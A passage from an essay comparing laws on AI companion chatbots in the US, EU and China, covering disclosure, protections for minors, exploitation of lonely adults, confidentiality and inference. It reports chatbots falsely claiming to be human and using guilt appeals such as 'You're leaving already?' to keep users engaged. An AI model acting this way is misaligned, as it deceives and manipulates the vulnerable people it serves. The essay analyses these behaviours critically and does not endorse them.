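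New York excludes systems that are primarily designed and marketed for research, technical help or efficiency. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is one of them, even though many people have romances with it. California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to include some general-purpose chatbots.

California's first companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect in January 2026. A company must disclose that its chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human, and it can't offer the chatbot without a suicide prevention protocol. From July 2027, it must also report each year how often it referred users to crisis services, without identifying them. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law has no rules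 on adults' chat histories or on adults who become emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

The disclosure rules may not stop a chatbot from claiming to be human. In November 2026, Phillips asked several companions whether they were human for an article in *The Ticker Tape*. One on the app Nastia replied that it was "fully flesh and blood", and characters on Character.AI and Kindroid also said yes. A platform in California might be able to comply by showing a notice beside such a conversation, while Washington's new law will require companies to prevent chatbots from making these claims to any user. Most people with an AI partner already know it is an AI, however, so a reminder every three hours won't help Dennis sleep without Nell.

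California protects children much more than adults. The governor signed the state's second AI companion law, known as Adam's Law, in September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces the first law's rules for minors on that date, but most of the new duties begin in July 2027. Companies will have to either determine each user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone. The table compares the protections for each group, using the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) for children and the state's other laws for adults.

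| Subject | Child in California from July 2027 | Adult in California |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | Referral to a crisis service and, if the danger is imminent, a notice to a linked parent or a direct route to a helpline | Referral to a crisis service |
| Simulated romance | The company must take reasonable measures to prevent it | No specific rule |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | The company must take reasonable measures to prevent it | No specific rule |
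| Discouraging breaks | The company must take reasonable measures to prevent it | No specific rule |
| Memory of earlier chats | Off by default, with exceptions from age 16 | No specific rule |
| Sale of personal information from chats | Banned | Generally allowed unless the user opts out |

Adam's Law also requires a company that has warned a parent or connected a child to a helpline over an imminent danger of self-harm to keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. This preserves evidence for a family that later sues, but the records include some of the most sensitive things a child could write.

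A second New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in October, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. It bans chatbots from using personal matters that a minor disclosed more than twelve hours ago or in any earlier session. If a 15-year-old tells a chatbot about her grandmother's death on Monday night, the chatbot can't bring it up on Tuesday evening. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

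This law also affects adults, because a company can't offer anyone in New York a chatbot that implies a personal relationship until it has checked that the user isn't a minor. The company must offer an age check that either avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company, and it must normally delete the age data immediately. Once an adult has passed the check, the limits on memory and emotional appeals no longer apply.

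Federal bills also concentrate on children. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require age verification. It would place few limits on what companies do with adults' chats.

Several of the biggest legal cases don't depend on the new companion laws. Kentucky isn't among the twelve states with such laws, so its attorney general is suing Character.AI under other laws. Phillips reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging, much as Kentucky does of Character.AI, that the company was running an uncontrolled experiment on the public. According to Jones, the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death was settled, so no jury decided what duties Character.AI had owed him.

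### Exploiting a weakness

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make informed decisions. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

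In guidelines published that month, the European Commission took the view that loneliness doesn't count as a social situation, because anyone can be lonely. It added that exploiting loneliness might still break the ban on manipulation. The courts don't have to follow the guidelines.

The requirement of significant harm also excludes many cases. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the message "You're leaving already?" kept people talking for less than a minute. A regulator would have trouble calling that significant harm, although it could point to a user who lost sleep to such appeals every night for a year. A chatbot that persuaded a widower to hand over his savings would be a much easier case. No regulator appears to have fined a companion app under either ban.

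Older consumer law may protect Dennis better. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, one sign of an aggressive practice is that a seller knowingly exploits a misfortune grave enough to impair a customer's judgement. This could apply to an undertaker who presses a new widow to buy the highest-priced coffin, or to a companion app that offers a widower an expensive upgrade on the anniversary of his wife's death. If the app's memory feature had stored the note "Widowed in spring", the company would find it hard to claim that it did not know about his loss.

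The directive covers commercial decisions, such as whether to buy, keep or cancel something. The Commission interprets this broadly to include continuing to use a free service, but a court might not treat telling Nell a secret as a commercial decision.

Users may also be able to challenge the terms of their contracts, because under EU law unfair standard terms do not bind consumers. Phillips reviewed 71 contracts from DNA testing companies and argued that they commonly included terms open to such a challenge. She plans to study the contracts of companion apps next.

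In the United States, the FTC can act against a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. A company would argue that Dennis could have avoided the injury by closing the app. His failed attempts to cut back would be evidence against that, especially if the company could see them in its records.

The FTC's study of companion chatbots, which began in September 2025, could have revealed how often this happens. The agency sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, using a power that lets it demand information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It was particularly interested in children and teenagers. It doesn't appear to have published any findings, but its similar study of social media and video services took nearly four years.

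The FTC has since opened a broader investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over dangers to consumers, according to Telecompaper's *FTC confirms investigation into AI companies over safety concerns*. It has also issued subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Neither step is known to have come from the companion study.

### China's combined rules

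China regulates emotional dependence and chat data in the same set of rules, in force since 15 July 2026. The rules apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer the public what Xinhua calls "sustained emotional interaction" (*China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots*, 2026). They don't apply to tools for work, study or customer service that provide no such interaction.

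Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises the duties. A company can't pander to users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer, and it can't design a service to replace social contact. When a user asks to leave, the chatbot must end the conversation, which would rule out the appeals that De Freitas and colleagues found. It also can't generate content that induces people to reveal private information. Read strictly, this last rule could forbid Nell from asking Dennis what kept him awake, so its effect depends heavily on how officials interpret it.

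Users can copy and delete their chat histories. A company needs a user's explicit consent to share the chats with anyone else, unless another law provides otherwise, and separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information. These rights apply whether or not the user is judged vulnerable. However, they restrain companies more than the state. Companies must keep network logs as the law requires, and the police ministry helped write the rules.

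Dennis's dependence would give him fairly little legal protection. According to the law firm シティユーワ法律事務所's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a company that notices signs of dependence must prominently remind the user that they are talking to an AI. It must also remind every user about the time after each two hours of continuous use. If Dennis seemed likely to harm himself, the company would have to intervene and promptly contact a guardian or the emergency contact he had named. That requirement might alarm someone who hides an AI partner from their family.

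Enforcement has been quick but uneven. *拟人化互动服务之变* (冯, 2026) reports that the app EchoMe disappeared from app stores after local officials intervened, and that a campaign in Shanghai removed 14,000 AI characters and other agents. After the rules took effect, another app still offered sexualised characters, including one described as a 16-year-old girl.

The companies behind Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three of China's largest general-purpose assistants, withdrew all custom characters in response to rules meant to protect dependent users. Zhang Linghan, a law professor whom 冯 interviewed, explained that the platforms hosted too many user-made characters to check whether each had become a companion. Doubao gave users 12 days' notice, and some who had grown attached to their characters wrote that they were heartbroken.

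Zhang also pointed out that nobody has set a measurable threshold for dependence or for an emotional state that requires human help. The ban on virtual partners for minors has also been hard to enforce. A month after the rules took effect, the Beijing News (新京报) report *AI陪伴新规满月* (2026) described a schoolgirl who used three adult accounts and one child account on a companion app.

The maximum fine under the rules themselves is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000. Character.AI was losing that much roughly every two and a half hours before its bankruptcy. The power to suspend a service is a far more serious threat to a large company than the fine.

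### Whether a lonely adult counts

| Law | Child | Adult with a diagnosis | Lonely adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Extra protection | Stricter rules for health data | The same rights as other adults |
| California and New York companion laws | Many specific duties by July 2027 | Disclosure and the suicide protocol | Disclosure and the suicide protocol |
| EU ban on exploiting vulnerability | Covered by age | Covered if the condition is a disability | Not covered, in the Commission's view |
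| EU consumer law | Covered by age | Covered by "infirmity" | Covered if a company knowingly exploits a grave misfortune |
| China's rules | No AI partners | No separate category | A reminder once the platform notices dependence |

The law seldom treats a lonely adult as vulnerable. 辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares a draft of China's rules with the first laws in New York and California. She concludes that the American laws leave the relationship to the user's rational choice and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, whereas China's approach recognises that users are vulnerable in that relationship. This fairly describes how the American laws treat adults, but the newer ones give children much less choice.

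China also singles out older people for guidance and warnings, but its law generally counts people as elderly from 60, so Dennis would be two years too young. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the rules for classifying vulnerable groups by a single standard and propose adding mental condition as a criterion.

That would help some people whom age limits miss. But Dennis has no diagnosis, and a platform would have to collect or infer facts about its users' mental health to apply the rule. A right to leave the conversation or delete the chats can protect him without an assessment of his mental health. It would also spare competent adults the insult of having to prove that they are weak to get legal protection.

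### A duty like a therapist's

The American law professor Jack Balkin has proposed treating companies that hold intimate data as "information fiduciaries", with duties like those of doctors and lawyers. Neil Richards, the ombudsman in the 23andMe case, and Woodrow Hartzog have argued for a related duty of loyalty. This duty would bar Nell's platform from using what Dennis told it against his interests, even if he had agreed to it. The platform could still charge him for the service, but it couldn't time its upgrade offer for a night when he was feeling low.

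Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, and that a business built on engagement will constantly have to choose between its shareholders and its users. This objection is strong against a vague duty that companies interpret for themselves, but weaker against specific bans, since directors have to obey the law even when this costs shareholders money.

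A duty of loyalty could also become an excuse for interference. A company might decide that Dennis would be better off talking to his son, and make Nell colder to encourage it. Some people would welcome this, but Dennis never asked the company to make such decisions for him. The duty would be safer if it only stopped companies from using people's disclosures against them and didn't require companies to improve anyone.

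Comparing platforms to therapists also creates problems. Since the Tarasoff case in 1976, Californian therapists have had a duty to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens, even if this means breaking confidence. A platform with the same duty might have to monitor all its users more closely. Calling the duty therapeutic could also make an AI partner seem qualified to treat people, which several states ban chatbots from claiming.

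A plain duty of confidentiality avoids most of these problems. The platform could use Dennis's messages to run Nell, but it couldn't give them to advertisers or other outsiders to use for their own purposes, and any later owner would have the same duty. If the company went bankrupt, its records would sell for less. Its creditors would bear a real loss, but Dennis wasn't confiding in them when he wrote the messages.

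### A legal privilege for chats

A duty of confidentiality stops a company from volunteering a secret, but a court can still demand it unless a legal privilege protects it. Sam Altman has argued that conversations with AI should have something like the privilege that covers conversations with doctors and lawyers.

In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the family of a man shot dead by a police officer sued and sought notes of her conversations with a social worker after the shooting. The US Supreme Court ruled that the conversations were protected. It reasoned that therapy depends on trust, and that patients who feared disclosure would say less, so much of the evidence would never exist. Justice Antonin Scalia objected that no privilege protects the valuable advice people get from their mothers.

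His objection applies well to AI partners. They have no licence, and millions of people confide in them without any privilege, so courts have less reason to think a privilege is necessary. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that attorney–client privilege didn't protect a defendant's exchanges with Claude, partly because he couldn't reasonably have expected them to be confidential.

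A broad privilege would also hide evidence of crimes and of harm that chatbots cause, including the conversations that families need when they sue over a suicide. The law could address this by giving the privilege to the user, and to the family after the user's death, so that the company could never use it to protect itself. But Dennis might not want his son to inherit that right.

A narrower rule seems more sensible. Police could still get a suspect's chats with a warrant limited to what the investigation needs. In a civil case, nobody could get the chats of people not involved in the dispute. This rule would have kept the 20 million ChatGPT conversations out of the publishers' copyright case, but it would also have made their claims harder to prove.

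### Limits on what companies may infer

Confidentiality and privilege protect what Dennis said, but a company can also work out things he never told it. Chesterman (2026) argues in *AI companions are coming. Privacy rules are not ready* that regulators should ask whether a company drew sensitive conclusions about someone, whether it needed them, and whether it used them to shape the person's behaviour.

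Some laws already regulate inferences about people. California's privacy law treats the inferences in a person's profile as personal information, and the EU's AI Act largely bans inferring emotions from faces and voices at work and in schools. But a chatbot can't avoid inference altogether, because it has to recognize that a user is sad in order to reply kindly. Lawmakers also require platforms to detect suicidal thoughts, estimate users' ages and, in China, detect dependence.

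The limits would therefore have to apply mainly to storage and use. A platform could conclude that Dennis was in immediate danger, offer help and then erase the conclusion, but it couldn't label him depressed and keep the label for marketing. Companies would object that they need data on long-term patterns to improve their safety systems, and anonymous statistics would meet only part of that need.

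Such a rule would be hard to enforce, because a model can treat lonely people differently without storing the word "lonely". Auditors could test for this by creating pairs of accounts that are identical except that one user has mentioned a recent death. If the bereaved accounts received more expensive offers, or more pleas to stay, the company would have to explain why.
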